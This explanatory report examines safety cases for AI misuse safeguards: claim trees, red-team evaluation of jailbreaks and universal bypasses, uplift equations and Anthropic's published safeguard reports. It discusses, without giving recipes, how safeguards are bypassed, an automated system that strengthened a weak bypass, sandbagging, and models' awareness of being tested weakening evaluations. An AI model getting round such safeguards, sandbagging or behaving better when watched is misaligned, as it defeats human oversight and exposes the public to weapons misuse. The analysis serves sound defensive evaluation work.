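# Safety cases as a basis for judging the severity of AI safeguard failures

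## What are safety cases and safeguard failures?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write them, and regulators look for flaws in them. Since 2024 the idea has spread to artificial intelligence, where a company that wants to release a powerful model has to explain why it expects the model not to help someone make a weapon or attack a hospital's computers. Much of that explanation now depends on safeguards, the measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model.

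Outsiders regularly find ways past AI safeguards, and somebody then has to decide how bad the failure is. In July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that no agreed framework existed for describing the severity of such a failure, and offered a draft of its own. A safety case is an obvious place to look for help, since a good one sets out in advance what the safeguards have to achieve and why the developer believes they achieve it.

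### Claims, arguments and evidence

Suppose a two-year-old is coming to stay for the weekend, and her aunt wants to show that the medicines in the house will not poison her. That is the top-level claim. A claim is any statement in the safety case that can be true or false. This one is too broad to check directly, so the aunt splits it into two smaller claims: every medicine in the house is in the bathroom cabinet, and the child cannot open the cabinet. Her evidence for the first is that she searched every room on Friday afternoon. Her evidence for the second is that the child tugged at the lock for twenty minutes on arrival and could not open it. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence and the claims: if all the medicines are in the cabinet and the child cannot open it, she cannot swallow any of them.

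*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses two methods to build this kind of argument. Decomposition breaks a claim into parts, and it only works if the parts cover everything that could go wrong. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can check with a similar one that can be checked, so that "she cannot open the lock" becomes "she did not open it in twenty minutes". This requires a further claim, which may be false, that twenty minutes on a Friday is a fair stand-in for a whole weekend.

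Then the grandmother arrives with heart tablets in her handbag. This is a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. The lock still works, but the claim that every medicine is in the cabinet is now false, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add that a case needs a stated scope and that readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. A case for this child this weekend would not cover her seven-year-old brother, who would need a new one. They also want the case to be about an outcome. A certificate that the lock meets a national standard may be useful evidence, but it does not show that the child is safe. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for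 Britain's nuclear inspectors, says that every claim needs evidence and that evidence has no value until someone links it to a claim. It also warns that an elaborate structure can create an illusion of rigour.

### From reactors to language models

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) traces the British practice to the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, which requires a nuclear plant to have a licence before it can run. A standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Other industries followed, mostly after disasters. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, and a major chemical accident at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive. From 1984, British manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write safety reports. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases later, after the Piper Alpha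 platform disaster killed 167 men in 1988 and Lord Cullen's inquiry endorsed the approach.

In each industry, assurance had traditionally meant following detailed design rules, and critics objected that these rules did not push developers to look at the safety of the whole system. A safety case regime instead requires the operator to work out what could go wrong and explain how it will prevent it, and the regulator challenges that explanation. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator accepts an installation's case, it is an offence to run the installation in any way other than the case describes.

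Safety cases for AI are newer and looser. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) set out a framework for them. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, made them a research agenda the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind referred to them in their safety policies. Practice has lagged behind the papers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star". That month, Cotra complained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. She was writing about the risk of humans losing control of AI, but her complaint matters for misuse too, because if a company never wrote down its claims, nobody can say which one a failure has invalidated.

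Some safety engineers doubt that AI researchers have borrowed the right ideas from their field. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests. They argue that AI safety cases rely instead on the developer having looked for problems at release and found none. That seems a fair description of much of the evidence for misuse safeguards, and it helps explain why a single successful attack can be such a problem. If the evidence for a safeguard is that skilled people tried to get past it and failed, then a successful attack is the same type of evidence against it.

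### Why safeguards have to carry the argument

Clymer and Gabrieli's framework sorts AI safety arguments into four kinds:

- Inability: the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with nobody restricting it.
- Control: the model could not cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring.
- Trustworthiness: the model could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
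- Deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human experts vouch that the system is safe.

The authors expect developers to move down this list as models grow more powerful. Inability is the easiest argument to make and the most reassuring while it holds. In the example of the aunt's house, the argument would be that she doesn't need the lock because the house contains nothing stronger than vitamin tablets.

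The template by Goemans and colleagues shows how an inability argument works for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the easiest routes to serious harm, such as a technically minded non-expert using the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then builds tests of the skills involved and checks whether the model can raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the model cannot do that, it presumably cannot help with harder attacks either. The argument works only if the model does badly on these tests, however good the developer's intentions or filters are.

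The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability should fall even before its test scores reach the danger threshold, because small doubts begin to matter as the scores get close. The tests may not represent the real skill, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or the model may be sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

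Several developers have now reached that point. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to its "high" risk threshold, and Anthropic applied a stricter tier of protections to a new release. In the summer of 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues wrote in *AI Security Leaderboard* that models were starting to cross their developers' own high-risk thresholds, and that outside evaluations confirmed strong abilities in biology and cybersecurity. That August, eWeek published *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

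*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concludes that once a model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs explicit mitigations and a safety case built on them. Arguments from control also weaken as models become more capable. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that these arguments assume testers can think of attacks at least as good as the real ones, which becomes hard to defend when the attacker is an AI system with the abilities of a human expert. This is less of a concern for misuse by novices, because the testers only have to outdo an inexperienced person.

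### Safeguards and how people get past them

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a hypothetical assistant capable enough to give real help with a large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper calls the assistant without safeguards, trained to answer every request, the pre-mitigation model, and the publicly available version with safeguards the post-mitigation model.

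The hypothetical developer has a fairly complete set of safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and checks users' identities to make it hard for banned users to open new accounts. A classifier, here an AI system that detects harmful text, reads each request before the model sees it, and a second classifier reads the request and the answer together. Users who keep trying to get harmful answers receive a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in serious cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of weaknesses, buys working attacks on black markets when a novice could afford them, and retrains its model and classifiers against known attacks every 24 hours. Real companies use versions of many of these safeguards. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it manually vets the users it exempts from its classifiers and hires outside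 firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of new attacks.

Refusals and classifiers block requests. Bans make repeated attempts harder, while bounties and retraining shorten the time that a successful attack keeps working. An attack that fully evades the classifiers can therefore still get its user banned or soon stop working.

A bypass is a technique that gets harmful or blocked output past the safeguards. Many sources call it a jailbreak. To find bypasses before attackers do, developers employ a red team, people paid to try to defeat the safeguards. The bypass they fear most is a universal one, which works across a wide range of harmful requests, though the sources disagree about how wide:

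| Source | When a bypass counts as universal |
|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues (2025) | Anyone can apply it mechanically to a question and get the answer an unrestricted model would give |
| CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) | The same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields |
| Timm and colleagues | It succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the five fields tested |

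A technique might work on four in five questions about explosives but on none about viruses. It would be universal by the test in the bottom row, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, but would probably fail the test in the top row. The word "universal" also matters in public statements. Anthropic called the bypass that led to the June 2026 suspension of its Claude Fable 5 model "narrow" and "non-universal".

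### Uplift, the risk threshold and defence in depth

The severity of a safeguard failure depends on uplift, the extra harm or extra chance of success that an attacker gains from the model compared with the tools already available. Getting a forbidden answer does not cause harm by itself. Clymer and colleagues calculate uplift as the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant on the market minus the expected harm with no assistant.

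The second term changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass that made a model find the flaw that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same bypass today, producing the same model behavior, gives an attacker nothing because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

Safeguards reduce uplift mainly by taking up the attacker's time. The evasion cost is the time or money an attacker needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. If it is high enough, most novices will give up or do no better than they would with a search engine. The safety case then has to show that the remaining risk stays below a stated level of expected harm, called the risk threshold.

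Researchers disagree about how to state that threshold. In Buhl and colleagues' illustrative sketch, risk is unacceptable if the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more per year. Goemans and colleagues decline to give a number because, they argue, nobody can yet evaluate one reliably and a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. Their objection is reasonable, but without some number it is hard to say whether a bypass has used up a tenth of the safety margin or all of it.

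Developers use several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself allow harm. Engineers call this defence in depth. Timm and colleagues compare it to an aircraft designed to land safely after one of its engines has stopped. British nuclear inspectors expect to see defence in depth in a safety case.

The comparison holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if the same wording fools both. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured how much a filter's strength depends on the attack, using 100 harmful behaviours and two small open models. One component blocked every request that carried a fixed string of attack text, but none of the hundred requests that an automated search had reworded into fluent prose. A separate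 guard model caught 96% to 98% of all the harmful requests. A developer that counted both as full layers would have two defences against the fixed string but, in effect, only one against the reworded requests.

### Two senses of severity

The severity of a safeguard failure can mean two things. Consequence severity is how much a bypass raises expected harm. Argument severity is how much of the safety case the bypass refutes or leaves unsupported. For example, suppose an aunt argues that her two-year-old niece is safe because the child can't open a locked cabinet. If the child opens it and takes out a sticking plaster, she is unharmed, but her aunt's argument no longer holds.

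The two can come apart in both directions. Clymer and colleagues simulate a release in which all the safeguards suddenly fall to a universal bypass. Novices who were getting nowhere start to make progress, and the yearly risk climbs. With the authors' example settings it takes three months to cross the threshold. The developer has promised to bring risk back down within a grace period of one month, by repairing the safeguards or, at worst, restricting access to the model. In consequence this is about as bad as a bypass gets, because left alone it turns the public model back into the unprotected one. Yet it refutes very little. The case never said that the safeguards would hold for ever. It said that if they collapsed, the developer would notice and act in time, and that may still be true. (The simulation is a toy, as its authors admit, and a harm that an attacker could bring about in days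 would make nonsense of a one-month promise.)

A researcher might find a bypass whose only notable effect is that the model locates Log4Shell. This provides no uplift, and the finding would score zero on the rubric in Anthropic's draft scale. But the researcher's notes might also show that the filter in the public product is a different version from the one the red team spent months attacking. The safety case depends on the claim that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones, and there is no longer evidence for that claim. The deployed filter may be just as good, but the red team never tested it. Its estimates of uplift and of the effort needed for evasion, and the comparison with the threshold, all rest on tests of the other version.

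## How does a safety case argue that safeguards are adequate?

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues makes fifteen claims, one of which is that the red team tested safeguards no stronger than the public ones. The developer and its product are hypothetical, so the case uses the letters X, Y and T in place of a kind of harm, a route to it and a limit on the risk. Some of the evidence mentions novices developing pathogens, so the authors evidently had biological weapons in mind. Three of them work at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute presents the paper as one path among several, and one that developers will have to adapt to their own products. The case is still worth examining in detail because it puts the evidence next to each claim, so readers can judge how good the evidence is.

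### The claims from the top down

The top-level claim, C0, is that the assistant with its safeguards does not raise expected harm above a threshold. The developer might measure harm in deaths per year or in money, and it sets the threshold by putting numbers on the risk levels that its safety policy describes in words. Because the model is too capable for the developer to argue that it couldn't cause the harm, the developer argues that the safeguards reduce the risk to what a less capable model would pose without safeguards.

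| Claim | In plain words | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | With its safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 together |
| C1 | The assistant can raise risk that far only by helping novices along one route to harm | Experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous abilities |
| C2 | While the safeguards stay up and the developer follows its policies, risk along that route stays below the threshold | C2.1, C2.2 and C2.3 |
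| C2.1 | The developer will correct a dangerous release within a month | The developer's stated policies |
| C2.2 | The evaluations do not underestimate the risk a month ahead | C2.2.1 to C2.2.4 |
| C2.2.1 | The main red-team test does not flatter the safeguards | The next four claims |
| C2.2.1.2 | The test requests resemble what attackers would ask | Expert judgement |
| C2.2.1.3 | The tested safeguards are no stronger than the public ones | The two differ only in how often the developer patches them |
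| C2.2.1.4 | The testers are more skilled than novices, as well equipped and well motivated | How the developer hires, pays and equips them |
| C2.2.1.5 | The model behaves in the test as it does in public | Reasons why a difference is unlikely |
| C2.2.2 | The developer does not overestimate the delay that account bans cause | A second red team, plus expert adjustments |
| C2.2.3 | The calculation of current risk errs on the high side | Expert judgement |
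| C2.2.4 | The forecast also covers a sudden collapse of the safeguards | Expert judgement |
| C2.3 | The forecast for a month ahead is below the threshold | The result of the calculation |
| C3 | The safeguards stay in place, or improve, for as long as the model is available | The developer's policies, and a judgement that no outsider could remove the safeguards |

(The paper's numbering skips C2.2.1.1.)

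The safety case depends heavily on C1. The developer studies one route to harm and one type of attacker, a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If the model also helps a trained virologist, or helps novices by a route nobody considered, the conclusion will be wrong even if the red team does excellent work.

Under C2, the developer makes three claims: it forecasts risk a month ahead, it takes care that the forecast is never too low, and it promises that it can fix any problem within a month. So if today's forecast is below the threshold, the developer should always have time to act before the risk reaches it. However, Clymer and colleagues word the promise in two ways. In their summary, the month begins when the developer sees risk rising towards the threshold, but in the full case it begins when the developer finds risk above the threshold. The second wording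 only makes sense if it refers to the forecast, since otherwise the real risk could stay above the threshold for a month without the developer breaking its promise.

C3 deals with safeguards that disappear. The developer has promised to keep them running, and the authors think that nobody outside the company is likely to have both the motive and the ability to take them down. Neither point covers a mistake inside the company, such as forgetting to switch on a filter. Here too the wording varies, as the summary includes a promise that the safeguards will remain effective and the full version does not. The argument does not need this promise, because C2.2.4 already allows for the possibility that the safeguards will one day stop working.

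### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

For the evaluation, experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover every stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions that a real attacker would need. If some requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can use milder ones instead, provided it can show that it trained the safeguards to refuse both kinds equally thoroughly. The engineers who build the safeguards never see the set, because they might otherwise tune their filters to those particular requests.

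The red team consists of contractors and participants in a public bounty programme. The developer hires contractors with a record of defeating safeguards and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the amount of risk they uncover. Bounty participants earn money only when they succeed. Contractors should not own shares in the company, since shareholders would profit if they failed to break the model and the release went ahead. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than their colleagues, to keep the rest from getting bored or lazy. Testers may use anything a novice could obtain, including other AI models, a cash budget and bypasses sold on black markets, and they know at least as much about the safeguards as the public will.

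A tester can reword a request, split it into harmless-looking parts, or abandon it for an easier one. She collects the useful parts of the model's answers and submits them, at most once every five minutes. A grader compares them with the answer the model would give without safeguards, and scores them from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as that answer). The tester sees the score and can try again. A real attacker gets no such feedback, typically learns that an answer was wrong when an experiment fails, and can't skip the hard stages. These differences make the test easier than a real attack, so the developer should end up underestimating how well its safeguards work.

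The example uses a grading method that falls between two alternatives. One would penalize wrong submissions heavily. This is more realistic, but it works only if testers don't already know the answers, and many will after months of testing. The other would give testers the right answers in advance and ask them to get the model to produce those answers without pasting them into the question.

Account bans need a separate test because testers who were actually banned would spend their time opening new accounts and find fewer bypasses. In the main test, the developer therefore tells a tester when she would have been banned, but lets her keep working and adds time to her record. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for methods the team cannot legally try. Suppose a tester gets five requests answered in 20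 hours and triggers two bans. If the second team needs 15 hours to open a new account, the developer adds 30 hours and records 50 hours for the five requests.

In the test, the developer patches the model every 24 hours, as it does in public, and also after every three successful requests. The extra patches seem to make the tested version stronger than the public one, which C2.2.1.3 rules out. The safety case argues that a novice cannot use more than three answers a day, because he has to do the work between requests. A tester has no such work to do, and with a new universal bypass she could get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon. The extra patches correct for this difference only if the figure of three, which comes from experts, is right. If an attacker could benefit from thirty answers a day, the test would make the safeguards look better than they are.

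Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests were answered after a given number of hours. The developer combines these curves into a single estimate of how long it takes to evade the safeguards, and extrapolates it beyond the range the testers covered. It then uses an uplift model to convert the extra hours into a change in expected harm. Testing continues after release, because far more people can then look for bypasses and share what they find.

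### Where the case relies on judgement

The method follows UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, which has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom. In the example, this is C0 together with the chosen route to harm and the definition of a novice.
2. List the safeguards. UK AISI distinguishes measures that stop users getting harmful help, such as classifiers, from measures that keep attackers out of the system, such as bans, and measures that keep the others effective, such as bounties.
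3. Gather evidence that they work. The hypothetical developer has the red team's curves and the test of bans.
4. Plan to reassess them regularly. It tests continuously and promises to respond within a month.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The claim tree is the argument that they are.

UK AISI also wants outsiders to collect or check the evidence, and sees value in showing them the final justification. In the example, contractors and bounty hunters collect evidence, but none of the fifteen claims is about anyone outside the company reviewing the result.

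The developer measures only the model's dangerous abilities, the hours that testers need, and the hours lost to a ban. Almost everything else in the tree is a reason to trust those numbers. Three of the claims rest on expert judgement alone: that the requests are representative, that the calculation of current risk errs on the high side, and that the forecast covers a sudden collapse. C1 also relies heavily on expert judgement, since experts have to decide what the ability tests imply about routes that nobody tested.

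The promises in C2.1 and C3 have the weakest support, because the only evidence that the developer will keep them is the promises themselves. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse before release how they would respond to a failed safeguard. A record of a successful rehearsal would be much better evidence than a policy.

Some of the evidence also becomes outdated. The authors argue that the model does not behave better in tests than in public, citing 2024 research to conclude that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. By August 2026, however, Anthropic considered that its models' awareness of being tested partly undermined its checks on their goals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks it could undermine them quite a lot. The authors also argue that even a model with bad goals of its own is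 unlikely to have goals that would be served by helping a novice build a weapon, and this reason has held up better.

According to the paper, the method works only if the attacker needs many answers over weeks or months, so that the hours spent getting past the safeguards add up and the developer has time to react. An attacker who needs only three answers has to get past the safeguards only three times. The paper leaves to future work harms that take only days, which is too fast for a one-month response.

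Threats with many routes to harm are also difficult to test, because no set of requests can cover every route. The suggested remedy is to test with a task that is unusually easy or close to legitimate work. If users cannot get the model to help with a simple piece of malware, they probably cannot get it to help with a harder one. The developer would also have to support that inference with data or expert opinion.

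Overestimating the risk also causes problems. The testers are more skilled than novices, get feedback that novices don't, and can pick the easiest requests. Each of these choices is sensible, but together they could produce an estimate so pessimistic that it would block a safe product. Clymer and colleagues worry about evaluations "crying wolf", and a developer that has seen several false alarms may well ignore a real one.

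### Anthropic's argument of May 2025

Developers' own arguments are less tidy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have endorsed safety cases in principle, but Anthropic has explained its reasoning about one set of safeguards several times since May 2025, so readers can see how well such an argument works in practice.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the company's tier of protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company's policy requires such models to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" them. Anthropic took this to mean finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. The report's main claim about bypasses is that universal bypasses are now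 significantly harder for attackers to develop or obtain.

This claim is about obstacles rather than the harm that C0 addresses. Anthropic says nobody can put a well-founded number on the risk, so the report has no threshold for a bypass to exceed. The report does contain one checkable forecast, in which Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. At the upper end, that is more than 70 days a year. The company considered this tolerable because an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and because bypasses tend to make the model's answers worse.

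The report's main evidence comes from a public challenge to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was about 50. After getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the last one. Anthropic also ran a bounty programme that paid up to $26,000, or about $520 an hour for a bypass that takes 50 hours to find. A developer could use this evidence to defend C2.2.1.4, the claim about skilled and motivated testers.

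The match between the tested and deployed safeguards is much weaker. The challenge tested an earlier classifier, and the classifiers in Anthropic's product are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms. They also cover a different subject. At launch they dealt only with biological weapons, according to Anthropic's companion report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Anthropic acknowledges that there is no guarantee the deployed system is as robust as the tested one.

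To narrow the gap, it replayed attacks from an earlier bounty. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for a previous version in which thousands of hours of testing had found no universal bypass. This result is reassuring about old vulnerabilities but less informative about new ones, which a skilled attacker would look for.

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure something the example case has to calculate, which is how much uplift people get from a model whose safeguards have been bypassed. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds, but no experience in biology, up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model plus a tool that applied a known bypass. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both others. The bypass worked,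 but the group using it did no better than the group with only internet search, even though technical problems had given the bypass group an extra day. With such small groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other bypasses degrade the model as much.

The company also tested how quickly it could repair the safeguards. After it generated variations on one batch of attacks and retrained a classifier on them, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, although putting it into the product could take days. The new classifier also blocked more harmless questions, and its false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

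If Anthropic learns of a change that could seriously weaken its argument, a designated executive must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. This is nearly the same promise as C2.1, but Anthropic published nothing like the simulation that Clymer and colleagues use to check that a month is fast enough. It also describes its list of possible responses as illustrations, not commitments.

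Several other parts of a full safety case are missing. Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders cannot judge whether it considered the right paths to harm. It provisionally left out attackers who get what they need in a short session, though it conceded that it was not confident about how likely they are. A table in the companion report lists the company's measures under the seven criteria of its policy, such as offline monitoring, the bounty programme and threat intelligence under "monitoring", but gives no reason why they were enough. In one respect, though, the company set itself a stricter test than the usual definition of uplift. It counts harm relative to the tools that attackers had in 2023, so it cannot excuse a bypass on the grounds that a rival's newer model would give the same help.

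### How the argument held up

In its February 2026 risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It also claimed that highly effective, publicly known universal bypasses were rare. It had not learned of any since May 2025, so its forecast had been conservative.

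The forecast was also fairly easy to meet. Anthropic counts a bypass as "publicly known" if an ordinary internet search for a term like "jailbreak" finds it. The company's contractors had found no universal bypasses in private forums either, but it admits that they may not have got into the right ones. Testers did find bypasses privately. Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix these, and was still working on the most recent when the report came out. The 2025 experiment measured how long it takes to retrain a classifier, which is evidently only part of the time it takes to fix a bypass, so a promise like C2.1 needs evidence about the whole process.

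In 2025 Anthropic called offline monitoring, which looks for bypasses in past conversations, an important backstop. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" this safeguard because the results were not useful enough to act on. That may have been a good decision, but in a claim tree it would have counted against the promise to keep the safeguards in place, and Anthropic would have had to explain why the remaining ones were still adequate. It listed the change without giving such an explanation.

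The February report comes closer to C0 in one place, where Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and says it has made one. It still gives no figure for "very low" or "significantly". Calculating one would require knowing how much Opus 4.6 without safeguards could help an attacker, and Anthropic had not repeated its main trial on that model. In the most recent trial, people using an unrestricted Opus 4 scored 63% on planning to acquire a biological weapon, compared with 25% for people with internet access alone. Anthropic also blacked out one of its eight threat scenarios and the whole description of one safeguard, for reasons of public safety. This may be justified, but it prevents outsiders from telling whether a new bypass affects the hidden claims.

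This makes independent review more important, but the safeguards have had only a limited amount. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI automating research, but not its section on weapons. American and British government testers have worked on the safeguards themselves. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how they challenged Anthropic's assumptions, pointed out where it needed more evidence, and built an automated system that turned a weak bypass into an effective universal one. UK AISI's principles call for this kind of scrutiny, although the account of it is Anthropic's own. The trust that oversees Anthropic can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, but according to Mowshowitz it did not do so for the next one, in August 2026.

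By then Anthropic had adopted something like a claim tree, but for a different danger, models with bad goals. It divided that argument into eight numbered claims, most of them with smaller claims underneath. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the treatment of chemical and biological weapons as "less formalized". Cyberattacks were not among the report's main threats, which Mowshowitz found odd. Because the report has no top-level claim about cyberattacks, a bypass that helps only hackers cannot contradict anything in it.

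The August report also disclosed that one of the weapons safeguards, Anthropic's biological classifiers, had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz explains that the traffic was exempt because it was labeled "internal use". In February, Anthropic had described its largest groups of exempt users and put the rest at a few hundred people. It now rated the biological risk as "low" and revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

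All of this could happen without anyone finding a bypass, so for almost a year the company's published evidence about bypasses had no bearing on it. The failure was in the kind of claim that C3 makes explicit. Clymer and colleagues support C3 with the developer's policies and the absence of capable saboteurs, but this mistake would have happened even with both in place. Regularly checking that the classifiers are running on every stream of traffic would be better support. Anthropic did run batches of test prompts to compare the cloud services that carry its models, but such a comparison doesn't help with a stream of traffic that it leaves out.

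The bounty evidence has become harder to interpret too. In 2025, Anthropic argued that an attacker was unlikely to find a universal bypass well before the many bounty hunters and other testers did. Mowshowitz concluded from the August report that UK AISI was much better at finding new bypasses than Anthropic's other sources. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had compared an automated system with the bounty hunters on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the bounty had run for weeks or months.

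This helps the developer find holes sooner. But the hours people needed in earlier tests may be a poor guide to how long an attacker with similar tools would need. Novices probably don't have a system as good as Anthropic's, but the claim that the testers are more capable than novices now depends on what software each side can get.

In the roadmap, Anthropic also promises to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they are today, but says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". A developer in that position can still promise to maintain its safeguards and respond when they fail. But to defend C2.2, it would also have to say how much protection it expects them to give over the next month.

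## How is a bypass turned into a change in estimated risk?

A red team might report that it needed 50 hours to get past a set of safeguards, but a developer can't compare 50 hours with a risk threshold stated in deaths per year. Clymer and colleagues use an uplift model, a set of four equations, to convert the effort needed to evade the safeguards into expected harm. When somebody finds a bypass, the developer can lower the estimate of that effort and run the equations again to find the increase in expected harm, which is the consequence severity of the bypass.

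### The four equations

A large attack takes a novice weeks or months of work, and most people who start will give up at some point. An AI assistant speeds up the work, so more of them succeed before they give up. Safeguards slow it down again. The uplift model needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| A_none, A_pre, A_post | Three scenarios: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards, the same assistant with safeguards | The developer defines them |
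| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
| D | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Threat experts |
| T | The time an attacker puts into an attempt, which varies between attackers | Threat experts |
| f_T(t) | The probability density of T, which describes how common short and long attempts are | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | The chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, with no assistant | Threat experts |
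| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using tests of its dangerous abilities |
| p_post(t) | The same chance with the safeguarded assistant | Equation 4 |
| r | A number of harmful requests | Equation 4 must hold for every r |
| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per unit of time with the unsafeguarded assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | The total time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests, a random quantity with density f_E,r | The red team |
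| R | Expected damage a year in one of the scenarios | Equations 2 and 3 |
| U | Uplift | Equation 1 |

(The paper also uses a bold T for the risk threshold. Here T always means time.)

The first equation restates uplift as yearly damage with the safeguarded assistant minus yearly damage with no assistant:

(1) U(A_post) = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

The damage with no assistant is:

(2) R(A_none) = a · D · ∫₀^∞ p_none(t) f_T(t) dt

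The integral averages the chance of success over attempts of every length, weighted by how common each length is. Multiplying this average by the number of attempts gives the expected number of successes a year, and multiplying that by D gives the expected damage. The paper prints p_pre in this equation, but under its own definitions this should be p_none. With p_pre, the baseline would already include an unsafeguarded assistant, so uplift could never exceed zero.

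(3) R(A_post) = a · D · ∫₀^∞ p_post(t) f_T(t) dt

This is the same calculation with the safeguarded assistant available. Nobody can measure p_post directly, so the last equation derives it from the red team's results:

(4) p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q), for every r

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes requests at a rate Q takes time r/Q to make r requests. With safeguards, he makes the same progress with those r requests but needs extra time E(r) to evade the safeguards. For example, at three requests a day, 30 requests take ten days. If evading the safeguards for those 30 requests takes another five days, his chance of success after fifteen days with safeguards equals his chance after ten days without them.

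### Three bypasses in a worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Ten novices a year attempt an attack, and they work on it for 2.7 months on average. Without AI, each month of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success. With the unsafeguarded assistant, each month adds one percentage point. The safeguards triple the time the work takes, so each month adds a third of a percentage point. The developer counts harm in successful attacks, which sets D to 1, and its threshold is an uplift of 0.05 attacks a year, or one extra attack every twenty years.

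Because the chance of success grows linearly, the integral reduces to a multiplication. With no assistant, the expected number of successes is 10 × 2.7 × 0.002 = 0.054 a year. The assistant without safeguards raises this to 10 × 2.7 × 0.01 = 0.27, and the safeguards reduce it to a third, 0.09. Uplift with safeguards is therefore 0.09 − 0.054 = 0.036, which is below the threshold.

| Situation | Expected successes a year | Uplift |
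|---|---|---|
| Safeguards intact | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| Bypass that yields only what other tools already give | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| Bypass that frees a tenth of the needed requests | 0.096 | 0.042 |
| Bypass that is universal and costs nothing to use | 0.27 | 0.216 |

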